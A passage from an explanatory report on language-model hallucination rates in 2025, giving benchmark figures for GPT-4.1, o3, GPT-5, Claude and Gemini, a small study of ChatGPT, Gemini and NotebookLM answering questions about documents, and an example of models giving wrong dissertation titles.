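| FActScore, false share of claims | 7 (GPT-4.1), 24 (o3) | 3 (GPT-5) |
| AA-Omniscience, wrong share of all questions | | 31 (Claude 4.1 Opus), 40 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
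| Questions about supplied documents, share of answers with a hallucination | | 30 (three tools combined) |

The last row comes from *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), which tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool for working with documents, on questions about a collection of documents. Hallucinations appeared in 6 of 15 answers from ChatGPT, 4 of 10 from Gemini and 2 of 15 from NotebookLM. With only 40 answers in total, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%, and the differences between the tools are even less certain. Most answers contained no hallucinations, but Gemini's faulty answers averaged four each.

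Individual failures from this period look much like those of 2023. On 9 May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a Llama model for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None searched the web, and each gave a different title and year, all wrong.

By the end of 2025, access to search mattered more than the choice of model for short questions. In long answers about well-documented subjects, GPT-5 made few errors even without search. People could therefore cite accurate figures from 2025 to argue either that hallucination was nearly solved or that it was as bad as ever.
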